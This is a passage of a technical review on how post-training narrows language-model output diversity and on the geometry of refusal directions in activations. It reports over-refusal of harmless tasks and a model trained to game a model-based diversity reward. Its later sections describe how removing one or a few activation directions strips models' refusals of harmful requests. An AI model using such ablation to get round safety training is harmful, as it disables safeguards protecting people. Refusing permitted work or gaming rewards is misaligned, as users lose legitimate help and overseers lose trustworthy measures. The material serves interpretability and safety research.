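If we apply this equation to the methods that start at 8% and 2%, and treat all wrong answers as one outcome, the ratio between the two methods is about 88 to 1 by the time accuracy reaches 99%. In the filtered model, the ratio would have stayed at 4 to 1. The effective number of correct methods is 1.06 instead of 1.65, even though both methods earned the same reward throughout.

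The paper overstates its case when it calls this collapse unavoidable. As accuracy approaches 100%, $a$ approaches zero and the drift slows. The drift stops if every answer the model still gives earns the same reward. How much variety the model loses depends on how much more likely the common answers become, relative to the rarer ones, before the errors disappear.

Changing the reward tests these explanations directly. The same study divided each reward by how often the answer appeared in the current group of samples, which removes the advantage of being common. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, the standard method concentrated on one region, while the modified method covered all four. The distance between the learned and intended distributions fell from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. GX-Chen and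 colleagues instead raise the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, and report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

The theory does not specify how much of the loss in a real model comes from each training stage. Karouzos and colleagues examined this in thirteen checkpoints of the seven-billion-weight Olmo 3, using sixteen answers per prompt on fifteen tasks that include mathematics, code, summaries, stories and contested questions. Their main measure, semantic diversity, is the average cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity) between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt.

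The checkpoints form three lines. The Think models reason at length before answering, and the Instruct models answer directly. Both lines go through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The six RL-Zero models come from applying reinforcement learning to the base model without SFT or DPO.

In the Think line, semantic diversity was 62% lower than the base model's after SFT, and the later stages barely changed it. In the Instruct line, it was 38% lower after SFT, and DPO removed another 23% of the base model's diversity. The finished Think model retained 38% of the base model's diversity, and the finished Instruct model retained 34%. The average Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 in both lines, so sixteen answers effectively contained fewer than two distinct ones.

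The difference at SFT probably comes more from the training examples than from the method. The Think examples came from two other reasoning models, while the Instruct examples came from a wider range of sources. The Instruct line also starts from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model, so its own SFT raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. This shows that SFT doesn't always narrow a model's answers. The number of sources may not be the only cause, because the Instruct examples also left out the reasoning.

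The effect of RLVR also depended on the model it started from. It slightly increased semantic diversity in the Think line and slightly reduced it in the Instruct line. But on grade-school mathematics, it reduced the Instruct line's diversity by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. RLVR was run without a KL penalty, so the filtered model isn't a reliable guide to what RLVR should have done.

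The RL-Zero models retained 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but most of them had also improved little. They answered between 50% and 61% of the grade-school problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Much of their diversity may have survived because training changed them so little, so the result is weak evidence that reinforcement learning preserves diversity when it starts from a base model.

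Sampling settings don't explain the losses. All the models were sampled at a temperature of 0.6, below the 1.0 recommended for the base model. The base model was even more varied at its recommended settings, so the comparison slightly understates the loss.

### Separating lost errors from lost variety

On six tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues computed semantic diversity for all sixteen answers and again for only the correct ones. If training had merely removed errors, diversity among the correct answers should have stayed about the same. The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model on three of these tasks. IFEval asks for text that meets requirements such as a particular format, while MBPP and HumanEval ask for short programs.

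| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Second fall as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% |

For the Think model, the same calculation gives 95% on IFEval and 65% on MBPP. The paper's text states lower shares, 83% and 38%, which don't follow from these averages. In both sets of figures, the share is much higher on IFEval than on MBPP.

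How much of the lost variety comes from removing wrong answers depends on how much variety the base model's mistakes added. Very different texts can satisfy a formatting requirement, and on IFEval the base model's correct answers were almost as varied as its answers overall. Removing the mistakes would have reduced variety only slightly, so nearly all of the fall is a real narrowing. On MBPP, and especially on HumanEval, the base model's failed programs were much more varied than its working ones, so removing them lowers the overall variety even if the working programs stay as varied as before.

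The correct-only measure is also flawed, because it scores the two models on different sets of problems. It requires at least two correct answers to a prompt, and the base model solved only 14% of the HumanEval problems even once in sixteen attempts. The base model's score of 0.123 therefore comes from a few problems, probably easy ones, while the trained model's score covers most of the test. A fairer comparison would use only problems that both models solved at least twice, with the same number of correct answers from each.

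Comparing two models with the same accuracy avoids part of this problem. The Think model without its reasoning and the RL-Zero mathematics model both solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as varied. Majority voting, which takes the most common of the sixteen final answers, raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and the Think model's by 7. Since both models made about the same number of errors, the difference in variety can't be due to the number of errors.

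Suppressing the Think models' reasoning also shows how errors can add variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that this never restored lost diversity, and on most tasks it had little effect. But in their results for the three summarization tasks, the finished model's semantic diversity roughly doubled, which a researcher who measured only diversity would have taken for a recovery. The summaries also got worse. On one set of news articles, a judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 98% of the time with reasoning and 50% without it.

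Variety and quality can also rise together, so a gain in quality doesn't by itself explain a loss of variety. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trained a model by rewarding answers that differed from its others, but only when they passed a quality threshold based on the original model's answers to the same prompt. Asked a hundred times to name a shade of blue, the original model gave 18 different shades and the new one gave 40. The new model's average score on seven ability tests was 10.3 percentage points higher. It produced this variety when its instructions assigned it different numbered roles, so repeated samples from a single prompt may be less varied.

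### Wording, meaning and approach

Whether the answers have narrowed also depends on what counts as a difference. The table compares variety in wording with variety in meaning in Olmo 3's stories, and adds a third measure from Karouzos and colleagues.

| Measure | Base | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct phrases | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Distance in meaning | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Logical disagreement | 1.16 | 1.12 | 1.02 |

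The logical measure uses a model to judge whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and a score above 1 means that contradictions outweigh implications. The score hardly changed for the Think model. Two stories can contradict each other about what happened and still have much the same theme and plot, so the nearly unchanged score may be consistent with the fall in distance.

In mathematics, a change of notation can look like a change of method when solutions are compared by their embeddings. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, asked annotators whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Solutions counted as different if they used different mathematical tools, set up the problem differently or took a different viewpoint, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry. Two annotators labeled each of 80 pairs and agreed on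 80% of them.

Standard measures often got these pairs wrong. In one example, two solutions used the same approach with different algebra, while a third used another approach in similar notation. The measures put the first two further apart than a pair with different approaches. Correct solutions to a problem share a lot of text whatever their approach, including the restated conditions and the format of the answer. Rewording a solution moved it further from the original than a solution with a different approach.

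To work at a larger scale, the team had GPT-5.2 sort correct solutions by approach, and it agreed with the human labels 85% of the time. They then trained two Qwen2.5 models with RLVR and counted the different approaches among sixteen correct solutions to each of 150 problems. For the smaller model, the average number of approaches per problem fell from 2.30 to 1.79, while its accuracy on a test of olympiad problems rose from 15% to 28%. For the larger one, the average fell from 1.96 to 1.76. The removal of errors can't explain either fall, because the count includes only correct solutions, in equal numbers and on the same problems. This is better evidence of narrowing than the correct-only distances for Olmo 3, although the models are small and the team chose the problems because they have several solutions.

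Rewarding variety during training didn't solve the problem. One method that rewards differences in wording kept its own measure of variety from falling, but the smaller model's average still dropped to 1.52 approaches, lower than with ordinary RLVR. About 81% of the method's later gain in textual variety came from greater differences in wording among solutions that used the same approach.

Lee, Kim and colleagues also tried using a second language model's count of approaches as the reward. Variety fell by 18% during training according to that model's counts, but by 38% according to those of GPT-5.2, which had no part in the training. The trained model had apparently learned to produce solutions that only the model giving the rewards counted as different. A measure of variety in the training objective is therefore a poor way to monitor the same run.

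### Counting the choices at each token

Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure variety from the model's token probabilities, without an embedding model or a judge. Their branching factor is

$$B = \exp\left(\frac{H}{N}\right) ,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's possible answers to a prompt and $N$ is their length in tokens. A model that always chose between two equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 2. The team estimated $H$ from fifty sampled answers per prompt.

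In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training generally reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, the reduction could be much larger, for example from 12 to 1.2. A few opening words may cause much of the reduction. When Yang and colleagues let a small post-trained model supply single words wherever a large base model was unsure, the base model's branching factor also dropped quickly.

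Post-training evidently removed some continuations that led to wrong answers. On science and mathematics questions, sampling settings that admit more unlikely tokens lowered the accuracy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model from 78.0% to 63.5%, but lowered the post-trained version's accuracy only from 78.5% to 75.9%.

The branching factor also usually declines as an answer gets longer, in both base and post-trained models. This happens even when the prompt is a string of random characters. Replacing the beginning of an answer with random tokens made the branching factor jump, and then it declined again. A checkpoint can therefore have a lower average branching factor just because it writes longer answers, so comparisons should use the same token positions.

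On story prompts, SFT reduced the branching factor of the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 by 42.3%, and DPO reduced it by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more than SFT did, by 25.6% compared with 14.9%. In another developer's models, SFT lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or a standard form of RLHF lowered it further to 2.17. As with Olmo 3, no single stage always causes most of the reduction.

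A model with a low branching factor can still produce many different sequences. With a factor of 1.2, a hundred tokens allow about 80 million effective sequences. Most of them could be paraphrases of one idea, or they could be different stories that diverge at a few important words. The branching factor can't distinguish these cases, so it is more useful as an early, low-compute sign of concentration than as a count of ideas.

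### Activation rank can rise while answers converge

The changes in output variety don't follow the changes in activation dimension that Li and colleagues found in Tülu.

| Stage | Effective rank of activations, Tülu 3.1 | Semantic diversity, Olmo 3 Think | Semantic diversity, Olmo 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Rose | Fell sharply | Fell sharply from base |
| DPO | Rose | Fell slightly | Fell |
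| RLVR | Fell | Rose slightly | Fell slightly |

In the Think line, the two kinds of measurement moved in opposite directions at every stage. These results are compatible because Li and colleagues measured how activations differ between web texts, while Karouzos and colleagues measured how answers to the same prompt differ from each other. A model can become more certain of its answer to each prompt because it distinguishes between prompts more sharply.

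A network with three prompts and three possible answers is enough to show this. Let each activation consist of the scores for the three answers, which the network turns into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum. Before training, the activations for the three prompts are

$$(0.5, 0, 0), \quad (0, 0, 0), \quad (-0.5, 0, 0) .$$

They lie on a line, so their effective rank is 1 after centering. The scores are close together, so the network chooses almost at random and gives nearly three effective answers per prompt. After training, the activations are

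$$(5, 0, 0), \quad (0, 5, 0), \quad (0, 0, 5) .$$

These points form an equilateral triangle, so their effective rank is 2. For each prompt, one answer is now much more likely than the others, and the effective number of answers per prompt is about 1.1. The activation dimension has doubled while the variety of answers has fallen by more than half.

DPO could plausibly have this effect in a real model. It pushes the scores of preferred and rejected answers apart. This may explain the rise in Tülu's effective rank, and it also concentrates probability on the preferred answers. A developer therefore can't conclude from a rising activation rank during DPO that the outputs are still varied.

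However, the evidence for this dissociation comes from two models with different base models and training data. Tülu's answers may not have converged during DPO, or Olmo 3's activation rank may have fallen.

A joint measurement would take both numbers from the same checkpoints before and after each stage. Olmo 3 is a good candidate because its developers released every stage. The researcher would run a fixed set of web texts through each checkpoint, as Li and colleagues did. The researcher would also run a fixed set of prompts in a single format and record the activation at the last token before the answer begins. That activation determines the probabilities of the answer's first token, so the two measurements would be closely connected.

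Each checkpoint would then generate many answers to the same prompts at the same set of temperatures. If the tasks are checkable, the researcher could separate correct answers from errors and compare equal numbers of correct answers from each checkpoint on problems that both can solve. For mathematics, the researcher would need to count the different approaches as well as measure the distance between embeddings. Repeating the DPO stage with different random seeds would show how much each measure varies by chance.

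If activation rank rose on the prompts while the correct answers to each prompt converged, the dissociation would hold within a single model. If rank rose only on the web texts, the explanation based on sharper separation of prompts would lose much of its support, since the model's answers depend on its activations for the prompts. If both numbers fell during DPO, the apparent dissociation would probably come from a difference between Tülu and Olmo 3.

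## Telling lost abilities from changed defaults

A model that sets every story in a lighthouse may have lost the ability to write about anywhere else, or it may only need to be asked for a different setting.

Researchers can tell a lost ability from a changed default by giving an earlier and a later checkpoint the same questions with and without help. They can help in three ways: by explicitly instructing the model to give a certain kind of answer, by showing it a few examples of such answers, or by drawing hundreds of samples without any guidance. If the later checkpoint's default answers have narrowed but it does as well as the earlier one when both get help, only its default has changed. If it does worse with every kind of help, it has probably lost some of the ability.

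One good answer in this test shows that the model can produce it, unless the answer was a lucky guess. A failure shows only that these prompts didn't work. Examples in the prompts can also teach the model a task during the test, so the earlier checkpoint needs to be tested with the same examples.

### Steering a model against its training

Dierking and colleagues ran a test of this kind on models they had trained to take one side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 two-option questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. The questions cover six value dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism. The team fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 for each side of each dimension. They kept about half the questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

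In the default test, the model answered each question without guidance. In the steering test, it received a description of one side's values and an instruction to answer accordingly, and a question counted as steerable only if the model could follow both sides. In the recognition test, the model had to identify which of the two options expressed a given side's values. The table shows the averages for Llama-3.1. Its last column gives the results after further training on recognition questions alone.

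| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Followed instructions for both sides | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognized both sides' answers | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Followed instructions in free text (1 to 7) | 6.28 | 5.85 | 6.63 |

After one-sided training, instructions to take the opposing side recovered almost none of the opposing answers in multiple choice, but many in free text. At one late checkpoint, the models chose the trained side's option on almost every multiple-choice question, whatever the instruction. When they answered in their own words, an instruction to take the opposing side produced an average score of 4.89, where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the instruction. A researcher using only multiple choice would have greatly overestimated the loss.

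Recognition training restored the ability to follow instructions but left the default mostly unchanged. The models in the last two columns took the trained side 100% and 90% of the time by default, yet one could follow almost no opposing instructions and the other could follow nearly all of them. The effective dimensionality of the default answers would therefore be a poor guide to whether these models had lost the ability.

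The recognition training may have taught the model the ability afresh rather than revealed one it already had. Dierking and colleagues also tried political survey questions, where the task was to answer as one of two demographic groups would. The original model recognized both groups' answers on only 13% of the questions. After one-sided training and then recognition training, the model recognized both on 64%, so the extra training had done more than restore what it could do at the start. The recognition and steering prompts also had similar wording, and each configuration had only one training run.

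Steerability can also fall when the default barely changes. In the RLHF runs with weak reward pressure, Llama-3.1 chose the trained side only 57% of the time, but its free-text steering score fell from 6.28 to 4.31. About 31% of its free-text answers were malformed, so the training may have caused more general damage. A developer who checked only the default would have missed the drop in steerability.

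### Base models that overtake trained ones

For problems with checkable answers, drawing many samples can replace instructions as a way to check whether an ability is lost. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses pass@k to compare models before and after RLVR on mathematics, code and image questions. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts, much as Tülu's DPO version did on AMC-23. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RLVR, while pass@256 fell.

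Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to the 25 hardest grade-school problems it had solved. The base model had at least one fully correct solution for 24 of its problems, and the trained model for 23 of its own. The pattern also held for code, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by chance. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs had the same entropy as the base model's improved its pass@k slightly, but it remained behind, so the gap wasn't just due to the trained model being less random.

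Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a base model's existing solutions more likely without adding new ones, and can leave the model unable to solve some problems it could solve before. By contrast, training on a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k they tried.

### Why the curves can cross when no ability is gone

Two pass@k curves can cross even if both models can solve every problem. Suppose a base model solves each of two hard problems in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 0.01%.

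| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 40.8% |
| 64 | 72.6% | 50.3% |
| 256 | 99.4% | 51.3% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% |

The trained model is better on average, but it falls behind somewhere between 16 and 64 attempts because it has become very unlikely to solve the second problem. With enough attempts it catches up, so strictly speaking it has not lost any ability. For a user limited to 256 attempts, though, the ability to solve that problem is practically lost.

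*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such losses may be hard to avoid. It treats a model as choosing among strategies shared across problems. If one strategy works only on some problems and a second works only on others, using the first more often means using the second less. The paper proves that when strategies are specialized in this way, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some problem. If the losses fall on the hardest problems, the curves must cross. A model that could choose a different strategy for each problem would avoid the trade-off, so how far the result applies to real models depends on how much they share strategies across problems.

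### Replies and newer evidence

RLVR has particular trouble with problems that a model almost never solves. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, samples a group of answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If every answer is wrong, none scores above average, and the reward gives the model nothing to learn from.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, designed a training method to address this weakness. In each of three rounds, they took up to 256 samples per problem to find problems at the limit of what the model could solve. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. On average across five models, the method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by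 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions may account for much of the gain, since Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026) tests whether published crossings are larger than chance would produce. To pass, a trained model had to be clearly ahead at some k and clearly behind at a larger one, with a margin of error that holds for the whole curve at once. Yang first tested nine public RLVR models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. Only one met the standard, and it failed after a correction for the number of comparisons. The other crossings could still be real, because some of the tests were weak. Yang estimates that one had only a 21% chance of detecting the loss.

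The token limit alone can determine which model scores higher. An answer that runs out of tokens counts as wrong, and the base models often wrote longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's answers ran out, compared with 12.2% for DeepScaleR, an RLVR model trained from it. DeepScaleR stayed ahead at that limit, but on the same 1,000 problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, it clearly fell behind at large k.

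Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. With 128 attempts per problem, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell about two percentage points behind their base model, while two with seven billion did not clearly fall behind. One of the smaller models was ProRL-1.5B, whose developers had argued that longer training on more varied tasks extends what a model can solve. It was 11.4 points ahead of its base model with one attempt and 2.1 points behind with 128. This is evidence against their argument in competition mathematics, but not in the other subjects the model was trained on.

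### The few problems behind the loss

Each of the two smaller models failed all 128 attempts on 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once. Without those problems, which were 3.1% of the total, neither model's curve crossed the base model's. DeepScaleR also solved 12 problems that the base model had never solved, so it solved 21 fewer problems than the base model overall.

Training could raise the solve rate on one problem and lower it on another that was equally hard for the base model. The base model solved each of two problems 14 times in 128 attempts, while ProRL-1.5B solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On the problems they no longer solved, the trained models gave the same wrong answer in more than half of their attempts.

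A model that fails all 128 attempts at a problem might still have a success rate of about 2%, so Yang took more samples. ProRL-1.5B made 4,352 attempts at each of 22 such problems from an earlier test and failed every time on 13, which puts its success rate on those 13 below about 0.07%. Yang also started some of its answers with the opening of a correct solution by the base model. ProRL-1.5B never reached the right answer in 288 attempts when given the first 128 tokens, and it succeeded only 17.2% of the time when given the first 4,096, nearly the whole solution. These problems come closest to a lost ability, because neither many samples nor long hints recovered most of the answers.

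Developers can detect such rare losses better by testing more problems than by sampling more answers to each problem. In Yang's simulations with about a million answers in total, testing 4,000 problems gave an 88% chance of detecting DeepScaleR's loss, compared with 49% for 1,000 problems with four times as many answers each.

Yang also compared training methods on a single base model. The base model gave an average of 18.2 different final answers per problem, compared with about four after GRPO and 8.6 after SFT on reference solutions. On 3,000 new problems with 4,096 attempts at each, the four GRPO models solved 10 to 17 fewer problems than the base model, a difference within the margin of error. The SFT model solved 24 more than the base model, even though SFT had cut the variety of its answers by more than half.

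### Variation across prompts

Pass@k treats each problem separately, so it can't show whether a model's answers to different questions have become linked. Suppose that four people answer two yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and −1 for no:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ -1 & -1 \\ -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

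Each row is a person and each column is a question. In both matrices, each question splits the group evenly, so the answers to each question are equally varied. But in the matrix on the right, a person's first answer determines the second, so the answers have an effective dimensionality of 1, compared with 2 on the left.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns That?*, built larger matrices of this kind from judgments about ownership. Their 42 scenarios include a person who weaves a rabbit from someone else's grass and a dog whose finder cares for it for years before the first owner reappears. The respondents, 108 people in China and 24 model configurations, divided 100 points among the possible owners. Each model configuration answered every scenario five times.

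They then counted the principal components needed to explain 80% of the variance in each matrix. Each component is a pattern across scenarios, such as a tendency to favor whoever made an object over whoever supplied the material. The count was 14 for the models and 18 for the people, so the models' judgments varied in somewhat fewer independent ways.

The gap of four components is modest, and the study's design may explain some of it. The 120 rows of model answers came from only 24 configurations, whose average answers can differ along at most 23 directions, while the 108 people could differ along all 55 directions that the scoring allowed. A fairer comparison would use one set of answers from each configuration and repeat the count for many random groups of 24 people.

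The models differed from people much more in the amount of variation than in the number of components. Along the 18 main directions of human disagreement, the models' total variance was 32.6% of the people's. People split into distinct camps in 14 scenarios, and the models agreed on a single view in 11 of them. For example, when a separating couple had to divide a tent, one group of people gave the buyer about half of the points and another gave the buyer all of them. The models gave the buyer 70 points, a compromise that neither group favored.

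Xiao and colleagues caution that these are default answers and don't show the full range of views a model can express. The gap also can't show what training removed, because it is between models and people, not between models and their earlier checkpoints. A developer could address both problems by assigning a model the same set of viewpoints before and after training and recording its answers in a matrix, with a row for each viewpoint and a column for each question. If the number of components fell in the default answers but not in the assigned ones, the model would still have the range but not use it unprompted. The developer would also need to report the total variance with the number of components, because a model that ignored every assigned viewpoint would leave only small random differences between rows, which can have a high dimension.

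### A shift that leaves the dimension unchanged

Fine-tuning can also change a model's default in a way that no measure of dimension would detect. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that had each learned one narrow thing, such as false facts about baking, a secret word or harmful financial advice. The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model and its original version, then averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

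This average difference often revealed the training topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When the researchers converted its average difference into tokens, the tokens included "cat" and "kitty". When they added the difference to the model's activations and asked for a joke about a barista, the answer mentioned a "cozy cat coffee". An AI agent given such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the training as agents that could only question the models.

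A shift that is the same for every text has no effect on effective dimensionality. Take four activations:

$$(3, 0), \quad (-3, 0), \quad (0, 1), \quad (0, -1) .$$

Their mean is $(0, 0)$, and their variances along the two axes are 4.5 and 0.5, so the participation ratio is 1.22. Now suppose that fine-tuning adds 5 to the first coordinate of each:

$$(8, 0), \quad (2, 0), \quad (5, 1), \quad (5, -1) .$$

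The mean has moved to $(5, 0)$. Subtracting it gives back the original four points, so the covariance matrix and the participation ratio are unchanged. A researcher who forgot to center the data would get a participation ratio of 1.03 and wrongly report a fall.

If the shift affects only some texts, the dimension can change. When a random half of a large set of texts shifts by a vector $\delta$, the covariance becomes

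$$\Sigma + \frac{1}{4} \delta \delta^{\top} .$$

With the same variances and the same shift of 5, the participation ratio falls from 1.22 to 1.09, although the model has lost no abilities in this case either. The ratio falls because the gap between shifted and unshifted texts adds variance along the direction that already had the most.

A researcher who has already collected activations to measure dimension can compare their averages between checkpoints with little extra work. The comparison may reveal less about ordinary training, because the traces it finds seem to come from training examples that all share one topic. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them.

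## How many directions safety training uses

Average activations can reveal what fine-tuning has taught a model, and they can also reveal a direction that controls one of its behaviors. To study refusals, a researcher runs harmful and harmless requests through the model, averages the activations for each group and subtracts one average from the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} .$$

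The vector $v$ is the refusal direction. To test its effect, the researcher removes the component along $v$ from the activations while the model runs, or adds more of it, and counts how often the model refuses.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction that controls refusal in each of thirteen open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many layers and token positions, and kept the difference that controlled refusal with the fewest side effects. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful instructions when the team removed that direction, and refused harmless ones when the team added it. One model, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The team concluded that refusal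 depends on a one-dimensional subspace, but later studies found more directions.

### Why one effective direction does not mean one dimension

A difference of averages is always a single vector, however many dimensions the behavior has. Suppose that requests about weapons, fraud and hate speech shift a model's activations away from the harmless average by

$$(3, 0, 0), \quad (0, 3, 0), \quad (0, 0, 3),$$

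and that the model refuses when the three coordinates of the shift add up to more than 2. The average shift is $(1, 1, 1)$. Removing that direction leaves

$$(2, -1, -1), \quad (-1, 2, -1), \quad (-1, -1, 2) .$$

Each of these sums to zero, so the model refuses nothing. Adding $(1, 1, 1)$ to a harmless request raises its sum by 3, so the model refuses it. One direction completely controls refusal, although the shifts span three dimensions.

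Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, prove a general version of this. They measure the distance between two subspaces by the difference between their projection matrices $P_1$ and $P_2$. If the true safety subspace has $k$ dimensions and the average difference lies inside it, the squared error is

$$\|P_1 - P_2\|^2 = \operatorname{tr} P_1 + \operatorname{tr} P_2 - 2 \operatorname{tr}(P_1 P_2) = 1 + k - 2 = k - 1 .$$

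Using more prompts can't reduce this error, because one vector can span only one of the $k$ dimensions. The proof shows that this method would miss any other dimensions of refusal, but not that they exist.

Principal components can find these directions. A researcher subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful request's activation and computes the eigenspectrum of the differences. Centering the differences matters because their mean is the refusal direction, and subtracting it leaves only the ways harmful requests differ from one another. In the example, the participation ratio is 3 without centering and 2 with it.

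### From one direction to several

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimization instead of averaging. They looked for cones in which every direction controls refusal. A cone contains every combination of several perpendicular directions with no negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. The weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew, and did so faster in smaller Qwen models.

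Perpendicular directions can still influence each other as activations pass through later layers. When the team removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also weakened. They therefore also required that removing either direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer. Several directions met this requirement and still affected refusal. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of them together reduced refusals more than removing the average-difference direction did.

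This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. But the size of a cone is the number of directions that can control a behavior when someone changes them. It isn't an effective dimensionality, because ordinary prompts may barely vary along some of those directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared average differences for eleven kinds of refusal and other non-compliance, including responses to requests that were dangerous, incomplete or beyond the model's capabilities. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet adding more of any of these directions made the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal.

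Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals of dangerous requests, but refusal rates in the categories unrelated to safety were still roughly 30% to 50%. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven categories reduced refusals broadly, as removing the average shift does in the three-dimensional example.

A model's activations seem to vary in more directions across mistaken refusals than across correct ones. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as translating a sentence about a dangerous chemical. Capturing 80% of the variance in its activations took more components for the tasks it wrongly refused than for the requests it correctly refused. Much of this extra variation may come from the tasks themselves, because activations for translation and sentiment analysis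 form separate clusters even when the model answers normally.

### How safety training changes the spectrum

Comparing a model before and after safety training shows more directly what the training added. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse a collection of attacks that had often succeeded against it. They fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones and counted the components needed to explain a fixed share of the change. They call this count effective rank, but it differs from the entropy measure of the same name.

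After SFT, one component was enough in each of the first ten layers. The number of components needed peaked around layer 20 and returned to one at the last layer. After DPO, the number kept rising through the last layer. The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse, and smaller ones responded to features such as role-playing and fictional framing. One small component helped the model recognize a particular family of attacks, so a researcher who kept only the largest component would have missed part of what the model learned in training.

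Training designed to make refusal more robust can also concentrate it in fewer directions. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original chat model, one trained with disturbances to its input embeddings, and one trained with disturbances to its activations. In the model trained with activation disturbances, the first two components of the differences between harmful and harmless prompts accounted for about 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model. Abbas and colleagues had expected this training to spread refusal over more directions. The table also gives the range of participation ratios consistent with these components.

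| Version | First component | Second component | Participation ratio | Refusals after removing its own refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.4% | 4.8% | 3.7 to 4.1 | 20.4% |
| Disturbed embeddings | 43.8% | 4.8% | 4.6 to 5.2 | 38.1% |
| Disturbed activations | 54% | 20% | 2.6 to 3.0 | 16.9% |

The order fits the idea that concentrated refusal is easier to remove. But the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% on 520 prompts could be due to chance, so the comparison depends mainly on the version with disturbed embeddings. The version with disturbed activations was also more robust than the original when the team removed a direction taken from the original model, so its concentrated spectrum was a weakness mainly against someone who had studied that particular version.

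The wording of the training examples may explain some of the concentration. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) studied OLMo 2 1B using stable rank, which is the inverse of the largest direction's share, computed without subtracting the mean. Each training example pushes the last layer's activation toward the vector for the correct next token. If every refusal begins with "I'm sorry", training pushes the activations for all harmful requests toward the same vector.

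The stable rank of the target tokens has a simple formula:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{1}{f_{\max}} ,$$

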